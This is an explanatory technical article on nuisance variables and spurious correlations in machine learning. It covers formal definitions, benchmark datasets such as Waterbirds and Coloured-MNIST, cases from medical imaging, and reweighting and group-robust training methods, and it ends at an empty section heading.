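# Nuisance variables in out-of-distribution generalisation

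## What a nuisance variable is and how it misleads a predictor

In machine learning, a nuisance variable is a factor that affects the data a model receives but has no stable relationship with what the model should predict. The background of a photograph is a nuisance variable when the task is to name the animal in it, and the make of an X-ray scanner is one when the task is to detect pneumonia. Nuisance variables mislead a model when they correlate with the right answer in the training data. The model can then score well by relying on the nuisance variable, but it fails on data where that correlation doesn't hold. This failure is part of the wider problem of out-of-distribution generalisation, which is predicting well on data from a different distribution than the training data.

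Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, illustrate the problem with cows, which usually appear on grass, and penguins, which usually appear near snow. Suppose a collection holds 500 photographs of each animal, with 90% of each on its usual background and the rest on the other. A rule that uses only the background, labelling grass "cow" and snow "penguin", gets 900 of the 1,000 photographs right, or 90%. Now take another 1,000 photographs in which the animals look the same but the pattern is reversed, with 90% of the cows on snow and 90% of the penguins on grass. The same rule gets 100 right, or 10%, compared with about 50% for tossing a coin.

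Real photographs produce failures of this sort too. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran pictures of cows through a commercial image tagger. A cow in a pasture was tagged "cow" with 99% confidence, while the top five tags for a cow on a beach included water and beach but no cow. A few pictures prove little, but in a larger experiment they trained a classifier on pictures from camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes, at ten locations. The classifier got the species wrong in 19% of new pictures from the same locations and 41% of pictures from new locations. The mix of species was similar in both sets, so it probably does not explain the difference. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the error still more than doubled at new locations. Background is evidently only part of what varies between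 locations. Lighting, camera type and camera angle also vary, and cropping does not remove them.

### The basic terms

The label, y, is what the model should predict, here the animal. The input, x, is what it predicts from, here the pixels, and the nuisance, z, is the background. A representation, r(x), is the set of features a model computes from the input and uses to predict. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training data, where loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse. A distribution assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of label, nuisance and input. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution behind the training data and the one the model meets later. A spurious correlation is a relationship between input features and label that holds in the training data but can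 change elsewhere.

Two variables are independent when knowing one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. Animal and background are dependent in the first 1,000 photographs, because cows appear in half of all the pictures but in nine in ten of those with grass. Two variables are conditionally independent when they are independent once a third is known. Horns and grass are dependent across the whole collection, because cows tend to come with both. But if horned cows stand on grass exactly as often as hornless cows, and the same holds among penguins, then horns and grass are independent given the label.

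Mutual information, I(y; z), measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. An even split between two animals carries one bit of uncertainty, and knowing the background removes about 0.53 bits of it. The figure is the same for the reversed collection, because inverting a rule that is wrong nine times in ten makes it right nine times in ten. Mutual information therefore measures how strongly background and animal are linked but not the direction of the link, even though a change of direction is enough to ruin the background rule.

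### Two definitions of a nuisance

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, call a variable n a nuisance if it affects the input x but is independent of the label y, so that I(y; n) = 0. Shifts, rotations and partial obstruction of the object are typical examples. They also prove that when the label takes discrete values, the input can always be written as x = f(y, n), where f is a fixed function and n is a nuisance. For a photograph, n can include everything that the label does not determine.

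A nuisance in this sense makes the task harder, because the model has to recognise a cow from any angle and in any light, but it carries no real information about the label. It misleads the model only when it happens to correlate with the label in a finite sample, as when most of the cows in a small collection face left. Achille and Soatto ask for representations that keep a classifier from overfitting to such spurious correlations in the training set.

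By their test, the background in the cow and penguin collection is not a nuisance, because it carries 0.53 bits of information about the label. Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022), in *Nuisances via Negativa*, use a definition that includes the background. They call a feature semantic if it relates to the label in the same way in every setting considered, and a nuisance if that relationship varies. The shape of a cow's head is therefore semantic, while grass is a nuisance even if it predicts cows well in one collection.

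Some work avoids the clash by using two terms. *Unified Adversarial Invariance* (2019) and *Invariant Representations through Adversarial Forgetting* (2019) distinguish "nuisance" factors from "biasing factors", which correlate with the label in the collected data but should not enter the prediction, such as age, gender and race in socio-economic prediction. In both papers, the model should be invariant to both kinds of factor, so the distinction matters more for explaining the source of the problem than for deciding what the finished model should do.

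The two definitions are compatible because they refer to independence in different distributions. Achille and Soatto require the nuisance to be independent of the label in the distribution that produces the data. For a nuisance whose link with the label can change, independence holds in a reference distribution, the nuisance-randomised distribution, where cows and penguins are equally likely to appear on either background. The background gives no information about the animal in that distribution, so it meets Achille and Soatto's condition there, but not in the available photographs.

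The broader definition requires an assumption. With enough data, an analyst can estimate whether a recorded variable is independent of the label. But whether a correlation could change depends on places and times outside the data, so a single dataset, with one fixed proportion of cows on grass, cannot establish it. Researchers in out-of-distribution generalisation mostly accept this assumption, because the variables that do the most damage are the ones that predict the label well during training.

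The similar term "nuisance parameter" in classical statistics refers to an unknown quantity in a model that an analyst must account for while studying another, such as the variance of a normal distribution when studying its mean. A nuisance variable here has a value for each example, and it causes problems because a model can use it to make predictions.

### The nuisance-varying family

To say precisely what may change between training and test, Puli and colleagues wrote down in their 2021 paper a set of distributions that they call the nuisance-varying family. Each member, indexed by D, has the form

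p_D(y, z, x) = p(y) · p_D(z | y) · p(x | y, z).

The formula describes how to generate one example. We first draw a label from p(y), say cow. We then draw a nuisance given that label from p_D(z | y), which in the first collection gives grass with probability 0.9 and snow with probability 0.1. Finally, we draw the image from p(x | y, z), the distribution of photographs of a cow on that background.

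Only the middle factor carries the index D, so only the relationship between nuisance and label differs between members of the family. The reversed collection swaps the 0.9 and the 0.1 and changes nothing else. The family holds fixed how common each label is and what a cow on snow looks like. It also requires every nuisance value to have nonzero probability under every label. If the training data contained no cows on snow, a model would have to guess what they look like.

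These conditions exclude many shifts. A disease that is more common in one city than in another changes p(y), and a new type of camera can change p(x | y, z). The camera traps at unseen locations also fall outside the family, because their backgrounds never occurred in training. But the family gives a definite standard, which is that a model should do well whatever p_D(z | y) is. The background rule fails this standard badly, because on some members of the family it does worse than a guess made without looking at the image.

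In *Nuisances via Negativa*, Puli and colleagues add semantic features, x*, to the data-generating process. The label and semantic features come from a joint distribution p(y, x*), the nuisance again comes from p_D(z | y), and the image comes from p(x | z, x*). The label now affects the image only through the semantic features, such as the animal's shape, and through the nuisance. The authors assume that the image determines x*, so a predictor that uses shape alone is possible in principle, although nobody specifies those features for the model.

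"Nuisance model" can mean any of three learned models. The first is a biased model that predicts the label from the nuisance alone, p(y | z). For example, it assigns "cow" a probability of 0.9 when the background is grass. Researchers use it to correct a second model. The second meaning is a generative model of p(x | y, z), which can produce inputs with the nuisance changed, such as a cow on snow. The third is a model that encodes the nuisance separately. *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck* (Jeong, Yu and colleagues, 2023) trains a network with two codes, one that predicts the label and one that helps to reconstruct the image but must carry no information about the label, as Achille and Soatto's definition of a nuisance requires. If the background carried 0.53 bits of information about the animal, the nuisance code could not contain the whole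 background, and the information that predicts the animal would have to go into the label code.

### Three recurring test sets

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from a few datasets in which researchers set the link between nuisance and label by hand.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They chose the backgrounds so that 95% of the waterbirds in training appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, while the test set splits each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds.

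*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced Coloured-MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task is to predict a two-way label, digits 0–4 against 5–9. In training, the colour predicts this label better than the digit does, but the test set reverses the colours. A quarter of the labels are also flipped at random, which limits any model that uses only the digit to about 75% accuracy.

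The chest X-ray dataset in the 2021 paper by Puli and colleagues combines images from two hospital collections, MIMIC and CheXpert. In the training data, 90% of the pneumonia cases come from MIMIC and 90% of the healthy cases come from CheXpert, and these proportions are reversed in the test data. Scanners leave traces across the whole image, and Puli and colleagues use the border pixels, which show no lung, as the nuisance.

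The same paper rebuilds Waterbirds and Coloured-MNIST with 90% pairings that reverse at test, using only the digits 0 and 1 for the latter. Ordinary training then gives these accuracies:

| Test set | Nuisance | Pairing as in training | Pairing reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured-MNIST | Colour | 90% | 10% |
| Waterbirds | Background | 91% | 66% |
| Chest X-rays | Source of the image | 89% | 37% |

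A rule that used the nuisance alone would score 90% and then 10%, which is what happens on Coloured-MNIST. This follows from the dataset's design, because colour agrees with the label more often than the digit does, so any method that maximises training accuracy ought to use colour. The Waterbirds model still makes some use of the bird itself and scores above the 50% expected from guessing, but a model trained on balanced backgrounds reached 90% on the same test images. The X-ray model scores worse than guessing. All three sets include a full reversal, which is harsher than most shifts outside the laboratory, so the scores are better evidence of what a model relies on than of how it would perform in use.

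A predictor also depends more on the nuisance variable when the variable is more strongly paired with the label. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation modelled on Coloured-MNIST in which the match between colour and label rises from 50% to 98%. As it rises, training accuracy climbs towards 99% and accuracy on data with the pairing reversed falls to 14%, while a predictor restricted to shape stays near 85% on both.

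When the test data resemble the training data, average accuracy can hide a model's reliance on a nuisance variable. Sagawa and colleagues therefore divide the examples into groups, one for each combination of label and nuisance value, and report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Of the four groups in the cow and penguin collection, the background rule gets every cow on grass and every penguin on snow right and everything else wrong, so its average accuracy is 90% and its worst-group accuracy is zero.

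On Waterbirds, a model given ordinary training had an average test accuracy of 97.3%, with groups weighted by their share of the training data, but 60.0% in its worst group. On a set of celebrity faces, with hair colour as the label and gender as the nuisance, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Training accuracy did not reveal these gaps, because both models classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly even in their worst group.

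Worst-group accuracy suits the nuisance-varying family because a predictor's overall accuracy can't fall below it on any member. The distribution of images within each group, p(x | y, z), is the same across the family, so the predictor's accuracy on each group is too. Members differ only in the share of examples in each group, which makes overall accuracy a weighted average of the same group accuracies.

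### The same problem in hospital data

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a naturally occurring correlation between hospital system and pneumonia in 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, but in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a network in Indiana. A neural network could identify the hospital system from the image alone, with over 99.9% accuracy for Mount Sinai and NIH.

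The authors measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Ranking patients purely by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH data. A network trained on the pooled data reached 0.931 on new images from both hospitals together, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from NIH alone. A large part of the pooled score therefore came from telling the hospitals apart. The network scored 0.815 on data from Indiana, but this figure is uncertain because the data included only 39 cases of pneumonia.

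Hospitals differ in many ways besides their pneumonia rates, so Zech and colleagues also built training sets that varied only in those rates. Each set had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the model did about as well in Indiana as on data from the two training hospitals. A tenfold difference in rates raised its score on new images pooled from those two hospitals, but not on images from Indiana. This is stronger evidence than the drop from 0.931 to 0.815, because only the link between hospital and label changed.

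More recent models have the same problem. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to add a single disease finding to real chest X-rays and then ran existing diagnostic models on the results. The added finding also changed the predictions for other diseases in every model tested. The least affected, a large general-purpose model called Ark+, still raised its predictions for all the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points when the generator added a lung mass. Some of the change may be legitimate, because the generator was imprecise. Radiologists saw an enlarged heart in a third to a half of the images meant to show most other conditions.

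## Deciding which variables count as nuisances

In Waterbirds, Coloured-MNIST and the chest X-ray data, researchers decided in advance which variable was the nuisance. A learning algorithm that receives only inputs and labels can't always identify the nuisance, so the choice has to come from knowledge of the task, how the data arose and where people will use the model.

### Why data alone is not enough

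In *Nuisances via Negativa*, Puli and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm succeeds on every nuisance-varying family. For any algorithm, there is a family in which one predictor is 90% accurate on every member, but the algorithm, trained on inputs and labels from a single member, does no better than chance on some member. This family depends on the algorithm, so an algorithm that fails on one family may still succeed on others.

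Training data alone can't determine which variables are nuisances, as an example with two features shows. Let the label be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the input consist of two features, a and b, which also take the values +1 and −1. In training, each feature matches the label 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. This training distribution belongs to two different families of distributions. In the first, a is semantic and matches the label 90% of the time in every distribution, while b is a nuisance whose match rate can change. In the second, the roles are reversed. Even unlimited training data therefore can't show which family the test data will come from.

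In training, both features are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. They disagree in the other 18% of cases, and each is right in half of those. A rule that follows the features when they agree therefore scores 90%, however it resolves disagreements. Let q be the probability that the rule follows feature a when the two disagree.

Now suppose that b's match falls to 10%. Both features are right in 9% of cases and both are wrong in 9%, while a alone is right in 81% and b alone in 1%. The rule's accuracy is

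0.09 + 0.81q + 0.01(1 − q) = 0.10 + 0.80q,

which beats chance only if q is above one half. If a's match falls to 10% instead, the accuracy is 0.90 − 0.80q, which beats chance only if q is below one half. No q meets both conditions. A different response when the features agree doesn't help, because in both of these shifts any prediction made from two agreeing features is right half the time.

| When the features disagree | Training | b's match falls to 10% | a's match falls to 10% |
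|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Choose at random | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Follow b | 90% | 10% | 90% |

The proof by Puli and colleagues uses test distributions in which the nuisance always or never matches the label, but the 10% version shows that a less extreme change is enough.

The features don't need to be tied either. If b had matched the label 95% of the time in training, ordinary training would have relied on b, and accuracy would have dropped to 10% if b turned out to be the nuisance. Coloured-MNIST works this way, with the digit as the weaker feature. The digit is the right feature to use only because the dataset's designers meant it to be. An algorithm that always preferred the weaker feature would succeed on Coloured-MNIST but fail on any dataset where the weaker feature was the nuisance.

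Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, describe a similar limit in medical imaging, which they call "no fair lunch". For any dataset, one can construct opposing causal models that fit it equally well, such that the same method is appropriate under one but not the other. They conclude that every method for reducing bias relies on causal assumptions, and on ethical assumptions about which causal pathways a model may use.

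### How researchers choose in practice

The pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues studied picked up on a metal token that technicians place on the patient during an X-ray. One could object that the token's position may differ at other hospitals, that the token has nothing to do with the lungs, that a wrong diagnosis could harm someone, or that no doctor would diagnose from the token. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, looked for these four kinds of reason in 287 papers. They found that 44% cited generalisation, 36% relevance, 28% harm and 18% how a human would do the task, and some gave more than one reason. Only 12 papers used a causal definition, although statisticians usually define a spurious correlation as a non-causal one.

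The reasons for counting a variable as a nuisance can conflict. Tides and the brightness of the night sky are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so a statistician would call the correlation spurious, but it is stable and a model could use it to predict tides.

Generalisation is the closest of the four to defining a nuisance as a variable whose relationship with the label varies. But as Bell and Wang point out, no correlation holds in every possible distribution, and researchers rarely specify which distributions they have in mind. Calling the background a nuisance assumes that people will use the model where animals and backgrounds are correlated differently than in the training data. That assumption might be wrong for a camera that will stay at one waterhole.

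Software can suggest candidates, but people still have to judge them. For *Salient ImageNet* (2021), workers reviewed 1,160 visual features that a neural network used on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and judged 160 to be spurious. Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the class. For example, a flower is a nuisance when the task is to name the insect sitting on it, but not when the task is to name the flower. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) reports that 63.8% of the spurious features its method discovered were core features of some other class.

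### Causal direction, confounding and selection

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) uses two causal graphs, diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effect, to make these judgements more precise.

In some problems, the input causes the label. For example, shoppers read a product review and vote on whether it is helpful, and the task is to predict the votes from the text. The nuisance is the review's sentiment, so an analyst may want the prediction to stay the same when "Great shoes!" becomes "Bad shoes!".

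In the other structure, the label causes the input. For example, a viewer forms an opinion of a film and writes a review to explain it, and the task is to predict the star rating from the text. The film's genre is the nuisance, and replacing the comedy actor Adam Sandler with the romance actor Hugh Grant may change the prediction. Animal photographs and the nuisance-varying family also have this structure. In the photographs, the animal and the background together produce the pixels.

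In both structures, the nuisance can predict the label without either causing the other. This can happen through confounding, where an unobserved variable affects both. People who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothing, and book buyers may also be more likely to vote a review helpful. Positive reviews would then get more helpful votes even if sentiment had no effect on how readers voted.

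Selection can also correlate a nuisance with the label, when both affect which examples enter the dataset. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and that most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do. Horror films in the dataset will then have higher ratings than romantic comedies, even if the two genres are equally good on average.

It helps to know whether an association comes from confounding or selection, because the two kinds change for different reasons. A confounded association changes when the common cause changes, for example when books are rare in the training data but common where the model is used. An association due to selection changes when the rule for including examples changes, as when a model trained on popular films has to rate all films. An analyst who knows how the data were collected can often say whether such a change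 is likely. The causal direction and the source of the association also determine which independence condition a training penalty should enforce.

Identifying the nuisance variable isn't always enough to fix a confounded dataset. If book buyers like detailed reviews and shoe buyers like short ones, a change in the mix of products also changes how a review's detail relates to its helpfulness. Veitch and colleagues note that learning to predict in a new setting can be impossible when the common cause, here the type of product, interacts with the rest of the input in this way.

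### When excluding a variable loses useful information

A nuisance may affect parts of the input that matter for the label. Veitch and colleagues give the example of an enthusiastic reviewer who writes a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. Sentiment then affects helpfulness through the text, and this could be true for any kind of product.

They call an association purely spurious when this doesn't happen. Write x⊥ for the part of the input that the nuisance does not affect. The association between y and z is purely spurious if

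y is independent of x, given x⊥ and z.

In words, once we know the nuisance and the part of the input it doesn't affect, the rest of the input adds no information about the label. One constructed example uses product reviews with altered versions of "the" and "a", where "the" becomes "thexxxxx" when an artificial nuisance equals 1. These words carry almost no information about a product's score, so a model loses very little by ignoring them.

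The distinction matters for counterfactual invariance, the requirement that a prediction would stay the same if the nuisance had taken another value. A counterfactually invariant predictor can use only x⊥. In the helpfulness example, it must ignore any detail caused by the reviewer's enthusiasm, even though the detail is useful in every setting. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best counterfactually invariant predictor is not, in general, the one with the best worst-case performance across the shifts they consider. The two are the same if the association is purely spurious and some further conditions hold, including that each nuisance value occurs with more than one label.

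An analyst who names sentiment as the nuisance may therefore exclude more than intended. The analyst may object only to the link that arises because book buyers vote generously, which could disappear, and not to the link that runs through detail. Veitch and colleagues let the analyst decide which of these links is spurious.

### Recorded attributes and stand-ins

Once an analyst has chosen a nuisance, most methods need its value for each training example. The simplest source is a recorded attribute, such as the hospital an X-ray came from. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) use such labels in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* and describe them as typically available at training time.

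A recorded attribute need not be treated as a nuisance if a model cannot detect it in the input, because the model cannot then exploit it. Jones and Glocker trained classifiers to identify patients' sex from medical images, and the AUC ranged from 0.986 on one set of chest X-rays to 0.642 on photographs of the retina. For several attributes and datasets, they then mislabelled a quarter of the positive cases in one group of patients as healthy. This did not significantly reduce the accuracy of disease classifiers where the AUC for identifying the group was below 0.9, but accuracy for the mislabelled group tended to fall more where the AUC was higher.

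If nobody recorded the nuisance, part of the input can stand in for it, as the border pixels do in the chest X-ray data. Puli and colleagues also used the border for Waterbirds, where it mostly shows background. This border is everything outside the central 196 × 196 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, about 23% of the total. The model still receives the whole image, and the method needs the border as a separate measurement of the nuisance only during training. Cropping out the border would not remove the nuisance from the X-rays, because the scanner's traces on the lungs would remain.

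Stand-ins can work nearly as well as recorded values. In *Nuisances via Negativa*, Puli and colleagues reweighted the training examples so that the nuisance no longer predicted the label, using either a recorded attribute or the image with its centre masked out. They then tested on data with the pairing reversed:

| Task | Ordinary training | Border as stand-in | Recorded attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
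| Waterbirds | 68.0% | 86.9% | 87.2% |
| Enlarged heart in X-rays (hospital) | 65.3% | 78.7% | 81.7% |

Pneumonia is harder: with the border as the nuisance, accuracy in the 2021 experiments rose from 37% to 61%, a large gain but still not far above chance. One advantage of the border over a hospital label is that it can also carry traces of the scanner used. Departments within a hospital may use different scanners, and neither X-ray collection records them.

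A stand-in for the nuisance, such as the image border, can include semantic features by mistake. If a bird's wings often reach the border, the method will treat them as part of the nuisance and train the model to ignore them. A stand-in can also miss the nuisance. If a dog often stands with the cows in the centre of the photographs, it won't appear in the border, and the model may go on using it. Without recorded values of the nuisance, there is no direct way to measure either error. The same risks apply to semantic corruptions, which scramble or hide the semantic features to expose what remains.

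### Age and sex in diagnosis

Patient age and sex are harder to classify than an image border, because they can affect the disease itself. Breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma is more common in people with lighter skin, so a model that ignores these facts may make worse diagnoses. But a model that relies on them too heavily may miss breast cancer in a man or melanoma on dark skin. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) treats the influence of such an attribute as a mixture of legitimate biological information and a harmful shortcut. It counts the influence as a shortcut when it makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance, and lets the user decide how much improvement is considerable.

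To test for this, they trained many versions of a model that encoded the patient's age more or less strongly, and checked whether stronger encoding went with more unequal error rates across ages. The link was weak for effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Patients with effusion were on average three years older than those without. The link became much stronger when they dropped patients to widen the gap to 11 years, and disappeared when they balanced the ages.

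The result for acne was different. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than other patients, the models encoded age strongly, and their error rates varied with age. But changing how strongly the models encoded age had no clear effect on that variation. A strong correlation between an attribute and a label is therefore not enough to show that a model uses the attribute as a shortcut.

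A model encoding an attribute is also not enough to make that attribute a nuisance. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that disease models encode age, race and sex across several types of medical image, and *SHORTKIT-ML* reports that sex and race often remain detectable even among patients with the same diagnosis. Among models that encoded age about equally well, Brown and colleagues found that performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age in those trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on the data with the wider age gap.

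Treating a relevant attribute as a nuisance causes errors, and one can calculate their minimum rate. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, consider representations that carry no information about a patient's group. Any yes-or-no prediction from such a representation flags the same share of each group. Suppose that 30% of men and 10% of women have a disease. A model that flags 10% of each group is wrong about at least 20% of the men, and one that flags 30% is wrong about at least 20% of the women. Whatever share the model flags, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points, the difference in prevalence.

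On Adult, a dataset for predicting income, removing group information in this way reduced the AUC from 0.89 to 0.79 and widened the gap in error rates between groups from 0.28 to 0.40. Removing it only among people with the same label gave an AUC of 0.86 and a gap of 0.08. Much of the damage therefore came from also removing the difference between the groups in how common each label was.

Whether to preserve such a difference depends on its cause. Jones and Glocker suggest that a domain expert examine each causal pathway. A disease may be more common in one group because of unequal access to healthcare, or one group's scans may show later stages of it because of local referral practices. Labels may also be less accurate for patients whose medical reports are in a particular language. In each case, the expert has to decide whether the model should use the resulting difference, and may accept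 an attribute's influence through one pathway but not through another.

### How a wrong choice shows

A drop in accuracy on ordinary test data doesn't show that a variable was wrongly chosen as a nuisance. Jones and Glocker prove that removing information about an attribute can't be both effective and harmless if the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. If ordinary training would have used the information, then the information was useful on that distribution, and a model without it will do worse there. This happens whether the attribute is a true nuisance or a cause of the disease. The two cases differ when the attribute's relationship with the label changes, because removing a true nuisance then improves accuracy.

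A model can score well on ordinary test data even when the analyst has chosen the wrong nuisance. In the two-feature case, suppose that b is the nuisance but the analyst names a. The resulting model follows b and scores 90% on data like the training set. It also scores 90% after the analyst reweights the data to make a independent of the label, as it would if the choice were correct. But when b matches the label only 10% of the time, the model's accuracy falls to 10%, which is worse than the 50% expected from choosing between the features at random.

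Worst-group accuracy can also miss a model's dependence on an unnamed nuisance, because the analyst defines the groups by the named one. A model could do equally well on all four combinations of bird and background and still depend on the type of camera. Finding this error requires data in which the unnamed variable relates to the label differently, such as images from a hospital or camera not used in training. If the analyst wrongly treated a semantic feature as a nuisance, accuracy on such data will be lower than it could have been, even though the model no longer depends on the named variable.

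## Balancing the training data so that the nuisance no longer predicts the label

Once an analyst has identified the nuisance, the most direct remedy is to train on data in which it no longer predicts the label. Such data rarely exist, but the analyst can approximate them by reweighting the available examples, discarding some or generating new ones.

### Weights that break the link

Puli and colleagues define the nuisance-randomised distribution as

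p⊥(y, z, x) = p(y) · p_tr(z) · p(x | y, z),

where p_tr is the training distribution. The steps for generating an example are the same as in the nuisance-varying family, except that we draw the background without regard to the animal. Any other distribution over backgrounds could replace p_tr(z), provided that every background keeps a positive probability.

The training distribution has nearly the same form, p_tr(y | z) · p_tr(z) · p(x | y, z). Dividing the target distribution by the training distribution cancels two of the factors and leaves the importance weight

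w(y, z) = p(y) / p_tr(y | z).

An example's weight is therefore the overall frequency of its label, divided by the frequency of that label among examples with the same nuisance value. The factor p(x | y, z) has dropped out, so nobody needs a model of what the images look like. In the collection of 1,000 animals, the weights are as follows:

| Pairing | Photographs | p(y given z) | Weight | Total weight |
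|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 450 | 0.9 | 0.556 | 250 |
| Cow on snow | 50 | 0.1 | 5 | 250 |
| Penguin on grass | 50 | 0.1 | 5 | 250 |
| Penguin on snow | 450 | 0.9 | 0.556 | 250 |

The usual pairings and the rare ones now each have a total weight of 500, so the background rule has a weighted accuracy of 50%. Training can either multiply each example's loss by its weight or draw examples with probabilities proportional to their weights.

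Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, write the same weight as p(y)p(z)/p(y, z). They distinguish this weighting from the common practice of making the labels equally frequent, which does not make the label and nuisance independent. For example, the animal collection already has 500 photographs of each animal, but the background still predicts the animal 90% of the time.

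Weighting makes estimates noisier, because a few examples count for a lot. The effective sample size measures this cost:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (900 × 0.556² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360.

An average over the weighted photographs is about as noisy as an average over 360 equally weighted photographs (the effective sample size), assuming that the quantity varies about as much within each pairing. Its standard error is 1.67 times what 1,000 equally weighted photographs would give. The effective sample size falls quickly as the correlation strengthens. If the usual pairings made up 99% of the collection, it would be about 40, and the five cows on snow would carry a quarter of the total weight. A model could then learn whatever else those five photographs shared, such as a fence.

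### Estimating weights for a complex nuisance

When the nuisance has only a few values, the weights can be computed by counting examples. No two image borders are identical, so Puli and colleagues train a biased model to predict the label from the border alone, and put its output in the denominator of each example's weight.

A flexible network can memorise the label that goes with each border in its training data. It then gives the correct label a probability of 1 for every photograph, so every weight equals p(y), or 0.5, and the correlation remains. Cross-fitting avoids this problem:

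1. Split the training data into several parts, called folds.
2. For each fold, train the biased model on all the other folds.
3. Use that model to compute the weights for the fold it has not seen.

Puli and colleagues note that overconfidence is common in deep networks, and cross-fitting does not prevent it on new images. Suppose the model reports probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 where the true values are 0.9 and 0.1. The rare pairings then get a weight of 50 instead of 5 and make up 92% of the total weight. As a result, the background predicts the wrong animal more strongly than it originally predicted the right one. Puli and colleagues suggest training methods that produce more accurate probabilities, or combining several networks.

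Correct weights average about 1 over the training data, so the average weight is a simple check. In the animal collection, it would be 0.5 for the memorising model and 5.5 for the overconfident one. It also helps to check the largest weights and the effective sample size. Capping extreme weights reduces the noise but restores part of the correlation. A cap of 3 would raise the effective sample size from 360 to about 540, but the background rule would then have a weighted accuracy of 62.5%.

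### Pairings that never occur

Weighting requires overlap, meaning that every nuisance value occurs with every label. Suppose the training data contains 500 cows, all on grass, and 500 penguins, 50 on grass and 450 on snow. Weighting can balance the animals on grass, but every photograph with snow still shows a penguin because there are no cows on snow to upweight. The weights look reasonable, since none exceeds 5.5, but their average is 0.775 rather than 1. The missing 0.225 is the share of cows on snow in the nuisance-randomised distribution.

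Measuring the nuisance in more detail makes overlap less likely, because some of its values may occur with only one label. If only one hospital prints a certain marking on the image border, and that hospital supplied only pneumonia cases, a border with that marking identifies the label with certainty. The analyst can collect or generate the missing cases, or limit the model to settings where both labels occur. A coarser measurement that leaves out the marking would produce well-behaved weights, but the model could still use the marking.

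### Discarding examples or focusing on the worst group

Subsampling balances the data without weights. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) defines it as keeping the smallest group and drawing a random subset of the same size from every other group. This would shrink the animal collection to 200 photographs, 50 for each pairing, and Waterbirds from 4,795 images to 224.

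Discarding data can help, although it seems wasteful when weighting the animals gives an effective sample size of 360. If a large network memorises the few rare examples, their larger weights may stop mattering. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which describes a software library for data from mixed sources, also summarises a theoretical reason for discarding data. Some classifiers separate the labels by the widest possible gap, so the most extreme examples determine where the boundary lies. A larger group tends to contain more extreme examples and can push the boundary towards a smaller group.

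Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) keeps all the data and adjusts the weights during training. Sagawa and colleagues minimise the average loss in whichever group has the highest:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of E[loss(θ; x, y) | g],

where θ stands for the model's parameters. At each step, the algorithm increases the weight of groups with high loss and then updates the model using the new weights. This protects against any mixture of the groups. It therefore also covers changes in how common each label is, which the nuisance-varying family excludes.

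Group DRO has little effect on a network that fits every training example, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. On the celebrity faces, group DRO and ordinary training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. When Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on large parameter values, which prevented a perfect fit, group DRO reached 86.7% and ordinary training 37.8%. The network still overfits small groups more than large ones. On Waterbirds, adding a term proportional to 1/√n to the loss of a group with n examples raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

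Fixed weights can reproduce the result of group DRO when the loss is convex (roughly bowl-shaped), but not always when it isn't, as with neural networks. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points in which group DRO achieves a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gives 1.0.

Subsampling and group DRO both need a recorded nuisance with few values. If the nuisance is an image border, almost every group contains only one image, so subsampling has nothing to balance and group DRO encourages memorisation. Puli and colleagues suggest grouping images by a summary of what the border reveals about the label, such as the estimated p(y | z).

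### How the balancing methods compare

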